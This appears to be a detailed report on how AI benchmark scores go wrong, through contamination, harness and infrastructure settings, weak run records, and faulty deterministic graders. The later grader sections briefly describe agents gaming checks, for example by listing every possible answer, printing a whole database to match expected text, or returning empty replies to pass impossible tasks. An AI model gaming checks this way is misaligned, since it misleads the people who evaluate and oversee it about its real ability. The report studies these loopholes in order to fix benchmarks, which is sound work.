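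Some maintainers replace the items regularly and can publish the old sets. LiveBench adds questions every week from sources such as recent news articles and scientific papers, and withholds the newest ones. But maintainers have to keep writing new questions, and many subjects have no steady supply of new material. If the source material is already on the internet, a model could also be trained on it before the test is released. And when the questions change, scores may rise only because the new questions are easier, so the maintainers need a way to link scores on the new set to scores on the old one.

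The Konwinski Prize, a competition on fixing software bugs, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on bugs reported in the meantime, so no model can have trained on those reports. However, entrants wait three months for the result, by which time a model may no longer be of much interest, and they have to hand over a model that the organisers can keep unchanged.

A fixed generator avoids the wait for new test items. It is a program that writes items from a template and a random seed, and works out the answer to each. The same seed always produces the same item, so anyone can recreate the test exactly if the evaluator publishes the generator's version and the seeds. New seeds give new items of the same kind. If a model does significantly better on the published seeds than on fresh ones, contamination is the likely explanation.

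Generators suit tasks where a program can compute the right answer, such as deciding whether a number is prime. They are much less useful for judging an essay or a legal argument. Their items also tend to resemble one another, and a developer who has the generator can train a model on a million of them. Testing with fresh seeds would not detect this, because the model has learned the template instead of particular answers.

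### Sequestered data and outside checks

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that puts a government laboratory in charge of the secret data. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can contribute a data set that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and developers can volunteer models. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring, and will publish the results with measures of uncertainty.

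The program is still very small. It started with three tests, in which a model receives text and an image and replies in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on tuning quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that confine single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. Each data set has a version number. The overview includes only one model, an open-source one from autumn 2025 listed as "Example Model 1". NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, but for now its *AITE FAQ* warns readers not to expect similar performance on other data and tasks.

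Secrecy makes such a result hard for anyone else to check. NIST can establish repeatability on its own, but reproducibility would take a different laboratory, which would need the data. Sculley and colleagues call the conflict between reproducibility and resistance to leaks fundamental, and they would give up reproducibility first. They work, or worked, for Kaggle, which hosts AI competitions, and they recommend relying more on competitions, so they have an interest in the answer, but the conflict is real. Narayanan and Kapoor could show what was wrong with the prime-number test because they could see that every number in it was prime. If the questions had been secret, the supposed collapse of GPT-4 would have been much harder to dispute.

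A trusted evaluator can ease the conflict. In some Kaggle competitions, entrants submit their models and Kaggle runs them on machines with no network connection, so the questions can't reach the entrants. Outsiders still have to trust Kaggle, but not every developer. An evaluator could also let a second laboratory run the same test under the same secrecy, which would provide an independent check without publishing the questions.

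Publishing the items later provides another check. The evaluator publishes a hash of the secret items at the start, as Epstein recommends, and releases the items and the stored outputs when it retires the test. Anyone can then look for wrong answers and regrade the outputs, but any faults will be found too late to help people who have already acted on the scores.

### Whether rankings survive

Many researchers accept that absolute scores are fragile but think the ranking of models is reliable. The best evidence comes from a rebuilt ImageNet test set. Recht and colleagues collected new photos from Flickr, the source of the original pictures, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time. They paid workers on the same crowdsourcing site to check the labels under the original instructions, then tested a decade of published models on 10,000 of the new photos.

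Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The top model on the original test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both tests, and the original leader came third on the new one, in a near tie with the winner. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

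A model that scores 80% on the original test would score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scores 60% would score about 46%.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S′*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*)]

Here *L* is a model's error rate, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the populations of images they were drawn from. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning models on the old test. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if one population is harder than the other. The third is sampling error in the new test set. At 95% confidence, it is at most about one percentage point either way, which is far too small to explain the fall.

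The remaining explanations are tuning and harder pictures. The newest models lost the least accuracy, which is why the slope of the line is above 1. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came after years of selection on the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they recovered the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest pictures they had collected. Their argument can't rule out that the old scores were inflated equally for all models, but that would not affect the models' ranking.

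So a decade of intense competition on one public test did surprisingly little damage to the ranking, while small differences in how people chose the pictures lowered scores by 11 points or more. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt builds a general argument on results like these in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". His most striking example is ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that researchers designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

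Hardt does not extend this confidence to language models. ImageNot controlled each model's training data, but nobody outside a company knows what its language model was trained on, so one model may score higher simply because its training data prepared it better for the test. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), an interview with Hardt, Quanta Magazine summarized his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

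The fix proposed in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) is to train every model on the same practice data for a benchmark before testing it. The researchers ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after this training. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs before the training and 88% after it.

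This is good evidence that unequal preparation distorts rankings, at least among small models. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the method requires permission to train the model, which providers of the strongest models may not give. It also ranks models by what they could do after further training, while most customers use them without training them further.

The choice of practice data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one example with an answer, and then trains the model on the test questions themselves, treating its most common answer to each as correct. When they prepared a group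 of mathematics models this way, the specially trained versions' average lead of 27 points over the base model almost vanished, although one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead.

Combining many tests into one ranking also makes the ranking less stable. Hardt compares this to an election in which the result can depend on who else is standing, because adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones. Rewording the items can also reorder models. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) lengthened, summarised, translated or rephrased the texts in existing tests of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. On English data, the average tau between the old and new rankings was only 0.555. Rankings from repeated rewordings of the same kind agreed more closely with one another,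 so randomness in the rewording was not the main cause.

Even a stable ranking is of limited use to someone who needs to know whether a model can do a particular thing. OpenAI tracks coding ability partly for its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge when a model's capabilities have become dangerous. A model ranked third on a leaderboard could be well above or well below the level the policy treats as dangerous.

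## Fixing the environment and recording each run

Two teams can test the same model on the same questions and publish very different scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the well-known case of LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its published scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, were 63.7 with one evaluation harness and 48.8 with another.

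### Why identical items give different scores

Harnesses may differ in whether their prompt templates include worked examples and in how they read the answer. One harness searches the model's free-form text for a letter, while another takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. A correct answer written as "the second one" can be marked wrong by a program that looks for "B".

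Sometimes the formula differs too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total prediction loss on the text and *N* is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues give both figures for two models:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
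| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

The loss *L* is the same in both columns. Llama's perplexity is about half of OPT's per token but 72% of OPT's per word, because the two models split text into tokens differently. Comparing Llama's per-word figure with OPT's per-token figure would make the models look even closer.

The software a harness depends on can change which items the model sees. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM harness and compared the results with HELM's official records item by item. They had no matching items to compare on one benchmark because the same recipe had selected different examples. They traced this to a change in the order in which the data-processing software returned rows.

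An agent's results depend on still more settings, including time and token limits. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. In the leaderboard runs for version 4.0, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or hit its output limit. The maintainers think a higher output limit, which they had not switched on, might have helped.

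An agent with internet access can search for the benchmark's answers, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests disabling access where a task doesn't need it. But an agent that can't download packages may have to solve the task another way, so the network setting belongs in the record too.

### What a container image fixes

A container image packages the files a program needs, such as system libraries, tools and data, at particular versions. Software such as Docker can start a fresh container from the image for every attempt, so no attempt starts with files left over from an earlier one. Epoch AI describes each Terminal-Bench task as a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script.

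A container image has a digest, which is a hash of its contents, and a readable tag, such as "latest", which its owner can move to a different image, as with a Git tag. Publishing the tag or the build recipe is therefore not enough to identify the exact image used. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) point out in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that MLE-bench provides its recipe and build command, but the digest will vary from one build to the next.

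Much of what affects an agent lies outside the container image. The host computer supplies the memory, processors and core of the operating system. Live websites, package servers and hosted models are also outside the image.

Changes in outside software can break tasks that worked when a benchmark was released. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the agents' ranking hardly changed. Changes in outside software can explain only part of that rise, since the team also looked for faults in the instructions and test scripts.

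### Anthropic's experiment on infrastructure noise

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much the host computer affects scores. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of cluster errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

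The mismatch came from how the cluster enforced resource limits. Container software has separate settings for the resources it guarantees to a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount that Terminal-Bench specifies for each task, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard used a service that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

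Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no limit at all. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. These are the results at three of the settings:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

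The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if resources had no effect.

Between 1x and 3x resources, far fewer containers crashed, but the success rate barely changed because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, the extra resources began to change what the test measures. Success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so even if every attempt that avoided an error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with ample resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

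One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they begin the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. So the memory limit affects which model looks better at the task.

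The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that providing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it has not rigorously tested other companies' models. Its staff also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this.

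Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed resources and the kill limit separately, with a gap just wide enough to prevent accidental crashes. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a limit of three times the specified amount reasonable. This limit probably removes most of the problem. However, a p-value of 0.40 does not show that the remaining effect is zero, and scores across the moderate settings still differed by almost 2 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

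Terminal-Bench 4.0 has adopted this approach. The maintainers ran the tasks with spare resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. This makes the scores steadier, but an agent that needs seven hours now gets the same score as one that needs ten minutes, so a buyer would also want to see the time and cost.

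### What a run record needs

An evaluator can't hold everything constant but can record what happened in each run. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template for recording a run, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists what evaluators should keep. The table combines the two and adds memory and processor limits, which the template lacks.

| Part of the record | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
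|---|---|---|
| Items and graders | Exact version of each, and the number of items | A reader mistakes a subset or a corrected test for the original |
| Model | Exact identifier, provider, serving software and run dates | The provider points the same name at a new model |
| Inference settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, seed if any, reasoning effort, maximum output | A cut-off reply looks like a wrong answer |
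| Scaffold | Version, prompts, tools | A better scaffold looks like a better model |
| Environment | Image digest, network access | A rerun uses different software |
| Limits | Steps, time, tokens, guaranteed and maximum memory and processors | A larger computer looks like a better model |
| Number of runs | Attempts per item, and how they become one score | A best-of-ten score looks like a single attempt |
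| Errors and exclusions | Crashes, timeouts, refusals, graders that failed to run, dropped items | Nobody can tell what the percentage is a percentage of |
| Raw outputs | Full inputs, replies, tool calls, final files and judge replies | Nobody can check or correct the grading |

The row on errors can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 50 and loses 6 to crashes in the cluster. Its score is 50% if the crashes count as failures and 53.2% if the evaluator leaves them out. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator states it and applies it to every system. Excluding every crash can inflate the score of an agent that causes its own crashes by using too much memory.

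The Network also asks evaluators to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, because an evaluation normally produces many logs that should not count towards the result.

Filling in such a record by hand would be tedious, but the harness already has most of the information. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agent programs save a record at the end of every run.

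### Recomputing a score after the model is gone

Epstein could easily regrade his stored replies because the grader only had to compare short answers with a new key. Other tests require storing more than the replies.

The evaluator should save the whole reply as well as the answer that the harness extracted from it. Anyone with the full replies from the 2023 programming test of GPT-4, for example, could strip the formatting marks and run the code, which would be impossible with only a table of passes and failures. Similarly, an evaluator who saves the total loss and the token and word counts can calculate perplexity per token or per word.

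For an agent, the grader usually checks the state of the files when the agent stops. In SWE-bench, the evaluator only needs to save a patch, a short text file listing the changed lines. A later evaluator can apply the patch to a clean copy of the project inside the archived image and run corrected tests. A desktop agent may leave its result in documents, databases and program settings, so the evaluator has to save any that the grader might inspect.

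It makes sense to run the old grader on the stored outputs before applying a new one. If this doesn't reproduce the published score, something is missing from the record, and the same gap would affect the new score. If the old grader was a hosted language model, it may no longer be available either, so the Network wants evaluators to keep the grader's logs alongside the tested model's.

Stored outputs can also reveal failures that scores don't show. In the HELM comparison, the official scores for Pythia, an open model, were zero on one reasoning test, and the stored replies were empty. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves, it produced real replies and scored low but above zero. The official zeros therefore came from a fault in serving the model, though the records did not always contain enough detail to find the exact cause of such mismatches.

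A change to the prompt or the memory still requires a new run, and Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to mark when one is needed. If the first number changes, evaluators must rerun the agents. If the second changes, they can regrade stored outputs, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Published papers often leave out much of this information. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after trying to decide which of two scores to cite for the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The scores differed by about ten points and came from reports that used different scaffolds. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which to use.

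One study examined twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for static question sets or short programming problems. It scored how fully each paper disclosed the benchmark's identity, the harness, the inference settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item. It did not score the harness for the static benchmarks. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. No agent paper disclosed the cost of running the models or gave an image digest.

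Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that part of the gap arises because the harness category lowers the agent papers' average. But by their own scores, the agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness, so removing that category would lower the papers' overall average to 0.36. The gap comes from the benchmark's identity, the cost and the breakdown of failures.

The cost scores also look inconsistent. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, received full marks for reporting the computing used in training. SWE-bench also reported this but received zero, on the grounds that it left out the cost of inference. If MBPP had also received zero, the static average would have been 0.59.

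One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass. For two agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor worked from the abstract and the code site because a web version failed to load, which may have lowered those papers' scores. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores in either direction. Three half-point changes would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would probably remain, but twelve papers are too few to represent the field. A low score doesn't mean the experiment was run badly.

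### Shared formats for results

Every Eval Ever provides a common file format for evaluation results and a public database for storing them. Each record covers one run and lists who ran it, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. A companion file can hold the prompts and outputs for individual items. Conversion programs translate logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into the format.

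The format accepts incomplete records because most existing results would fail a stricter rule. It also keeps conflicting results, so both LLaMA scores can stay in the database with the difference in harness visible. Contributors can correct or retract a record but can't silently overwrite it. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the database at about 230,000 results and the cost of reproducing them at up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

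*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and presents them as readable pages. It flags results that lack basic settings or conflict with someone else's. Researchers can see the missing fields by name, and policymakers can read a summary of the problem in ordinary language.

Their reproducibility check requires only the temperature and the maximum output length, plus the harness, the plan and the limits if the test involves agents. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one of these, and every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

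These figures cover only what the database records, and some of the missing settings may be in a paper's appendix but not in the database. Most of the results come from a few large sources. Temperature is missing from 93.9% of the results in Evaluation Cards, but Batzner and colleagues found that it was present in 23% of records on average when they gave each of 31 source formats equal weight. Evaluation Cards takes its run data from Every Eval Ever, so the two projects don't provide independent evidence.

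Only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 showed a gap above the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues use. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of those gaps may be ordinary variation on short tests. A result that passes every check may still be hard to reproduce, because the basic settings do not include hardware or random seeds.

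### What the NIST draft asks for

NIST AI 800-2 is the US government's voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The Network's July guidance cites the January text, which still appeared to be a draft in early December. NIST has also drafted guidance on evaluating how much AI helps people carry out a task. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened that draft for comment on 24 November under a new numbering scheme. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

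AI 800-2 calls on evaluators to document their protocol settings, track their results, and report statistical uncertainty. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it also calls on them to share details and data, consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. It warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the environment, which is the problem Anthropic ran into with memory.

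The draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. With one run, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably. If the failures are consistent, a company could route those tasks to a person.

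## Deterministic checks and the errors they make

A deterministic check is a grading rule written as code that always gives the same verdict for the same output and environment state. Anyone can repeat the grading on saved outputs, but a check that was wrong the first time will be wrong again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends deterministic checks wherever a task allows them, because they are fast, cheap and easy to debug. Their main weakness is that they can mark a valid answer wrong because it takes an unexpected form.

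A check makes a false rejection when it fails a correct output and a false acceptance when it passes an incorrect one. A deterministic check repeats either error every time it runs on the same output, so rerunning it will not expose the error. In metrology terms, the check has perfect repeatability, but its verdicts may still be invalid.

Let *p* be the share of a system's outputs that are really correct, *r* the share of correct outputs that the check rejects, and *a* the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. Then:

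measured score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose *r* and *a* are both 10%. A system that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 34%. The check underrates the strong system, overrates the weak one and shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 48. More runs would make the estimates of 82% and 34% more precise but would not correct these errors. The ranking is unchanged here because the error rates are the same for both systems, but a check may make more errors on one system's answers than on another's.

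### Matching text and structure

The table gives a small example of each common kind of check, with a verdict that is wrong or at least misleading.

| Check | Rule | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized exact match | After removing capitals and the final full stop, the reply must equal "canberra" | "It's Canberra." | Fail, though the answer is right |
| Schema validation | The field "total" must contain a number | A total of 500 for an invoice of 50 | Pass, though the data is wrong |
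| Verifiable instruction | The summary must have at most 50 words | "I would rather not." | Pass, though there is no summary |
| Unit test | The median of 3, 1 and 2 must come out as 2 | A program that always returns 2 | Pass, though the program is useless |
| State comparison | Order 17 must end up cancelled | The agent cancels orders 17 and 18 | Pass, though the agent did damage |

Exact match works well when the right answer has one short form, such as a date or the letter of an option. Normalization removes differences that don't matter, but only those that someone anticipated. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on this test. It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed several faults in the tasks and grading and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, so the grading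 faults account for only part of the increase.

Some graders look for the right answer anywhere in the reply, which tolerates extra words but also accepts "the answer is not 12" when the answer is 12. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn about such negations and about agents that list every possible answer. They found the second problem in τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. For a few tasks, the grader looks for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes.

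Loose matching can make a checker accept most wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a mathematics checker deliberately built to accept a reply if the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer. It passed 83% of the wrong replies in the experiment, while a strict version passed none. The researchers generated those replies themselves, so the figure doesn't show how common the fault is in real benchmarks.

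A text check can also look for the wrong text. In one task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent took all five expected actions, left the database in the right state, and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The checker looked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and failed the agent. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) found this error by reading the full conversation record, as they report in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*.

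A schema specifies which fields a piece of data must have and the type of each. Schema validation shows that another program will be able to read the output, but not that the values are true. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to extract facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, followed the schema in 99.3% of its replies, but only 79.8% of its values matched the answer key, and 46.9% of its replies were right in every field. In one example, a reply said "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", an error that schema validation does not catch.

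The gap between 99.3% and 79.8% probably overstates how often the data was wrong, because the second figure comes from exact matching. Exact matching gives zero to a reply of "United States" when the key has "American", and to the right values in the wrong order. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites measurements in which forcing models to follow a schema produced more valid replies and also more replies that were valid but wrong. An evaluator would miss the increase in wrong replies unless they reported accuracy separately from validity.

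IFEval is the standard test of whether models follow verifiable instructions, which are requests that code can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) acknowledges that IFEval checks these constraints but does not assess whether the reply performs the requested task. A high score therefore shows only that a model can meet such constraints.

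Automatic checks can misjudge even simple format rules. *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction-following in Brazilian Portuguese, reports an audit in which people reviewed 100 automatic verdicts and disagreed with eight, all false rejections. In five of those cases, the prompt asked for a bulleted list, and the checker required a minimum number of bullets that the prompt never mentioned. The audit found no false acceptances, but only 39 of the replies were actually wrong, so it could easily have missed a false acceptance rate of 3 or 4%.

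### What unit tests establish

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench uses two sets of tests for each bug. One set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed, and the other passes both before and after, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it behaves as intended on every input, which no finite set of tests can establish.

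Another limitation of SWE-bench is that it judges everyone else's fixes with tests the projects' developers wrote to check their own. Such a test may depend on details of the original fix that no other programmer would reproduce. It may also miss mistakes that the developer didn't make but an AI system does.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. The audit found the faulty tests behind OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that any of them flagged.

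They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow: they demanded a particular implementation and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide: they checked for behaviour that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

All these percentages are shares of the 138 hard problems. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because a test that rejects correct fixes makes a problem look hard and so more likely to be audited. The audit would also have missed most problems whose tests accept wrong fixes, because such tests make a problem easy and o3 would have solved it consistently.

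The test for the problem pylint-4551 is too narrow. The problem concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. According to the description, the diagrams should use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the test file imports a function of that name, which isn't in the problem description. If a model solves the problem without creating a function with exactly that name, the import fails and Python stops before running any test in the file, so the model fails even if its diagrams are right.

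In sympy-18199 the tests are too broad. The developers fixed three bugs in one mathematical function together, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Both kinds of flaw favour a model that has memorised the original fix from its training data.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, working five to a task, identified 249. The engineers more often blamed tests that let incomplete fixes pass, choosing this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared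 with 4.1% for the agents.

The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since it failed fewer than 20% of all tasks. Some broken tasks can therefore still be passed, and removing the broken tasks could raise or lower a model's score.

### Wrong programs that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked directly for false acceptances by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model make small changes to each bug's official fix to produce wrong fixes that still passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new ones rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped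 to fifth place.

One of the bugs involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it but would crash if someone had set the password as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the bug report does not mention numeric passwords, so an auditor using OpenAI's categories might call the new test too wide.

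This difficulty affects the whole estimate. Yu and colleagues read through their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 problems required details of the official fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. If they had left the 53 problems out instead, the new tests would have rejected 15% of the patches. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, rejected under 1%. So the original tests clearly accept some wrong patches, but the share found depends heavily on how thoroughly people check and what they think the bug report requires.

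Tests are more dependable when the task has an exact specification. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a check of 216 patches for short programming problems. The patches had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. The researchers submitted them to LeetCode, a website with its own larger set of hidden tests, and it rejected only four.

The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast programs for GPUs, compares each program's output with a reference output on random arrays of numbers. It varied the numbers but never the arrays' shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points. Random inputs can also be useless for a particular function. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a test that uses only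 negative numbers can't distinguish a correct ReLU program from one that always returns zero.

### Comparing the final state

When an agent acts inside other software, the grader can inspect what the agent changed instead of what it wrote. For example, if a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the grader looks for the reservation in the database. This also allows for different ways of doing the task, since only the result counts.

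A result is correct if the agent made the requested change and changed nothing else. Graders are much better at checking the first condition than the second. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) hand-edited correct runs from two agent benchmarks. One of them, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps and includes a task to request money from colleagues who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one colleague received it twice, and the run still passed. The tests checked that each new request matched a colleague who owed money, but did not count the requests.

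The graders caught every edit that left the work undone or entered a wrong value. In AppWorld, they missed duplicates in two of the 16 task types. In WorkArena, which tests work on business software in a browser, all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra form field passed when the grader ran once at the end. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so these results show that the loopholes exist but not how often agents make these mistakes. Duplicates are a realistic mistake, though, since 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline results had sent the same payment request twice. Some developers also use these tests as the reward when training agents, which would reward a run with a duplicate as highly as a correct one.

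If the right result is an unchanged database, an agent can pass by doing nothing. Some airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% reported for an agent built on GPT-4o.

State comparison can also be too strict. BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, sometimes compares a whole record when only a few fields matter, so a difference in punctuation can cause a task to be marked as failed. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 200 of BFCL's verdicts for one model, and the experts disagreed with 40. On τ²-bench they disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts, eight of them false rejections and three false acceptances.

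### When the grader never runs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose creators include Kapoor and Narayanan, compares agents on many benchmarks. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, it ran nine models in both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for that benchmark, and Generalist, a general-purpose one. Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower on the 41 tasks that involve reading or changing the database. A reader might reasonably have concluded that a general-purpose agent is worse at these tasks.

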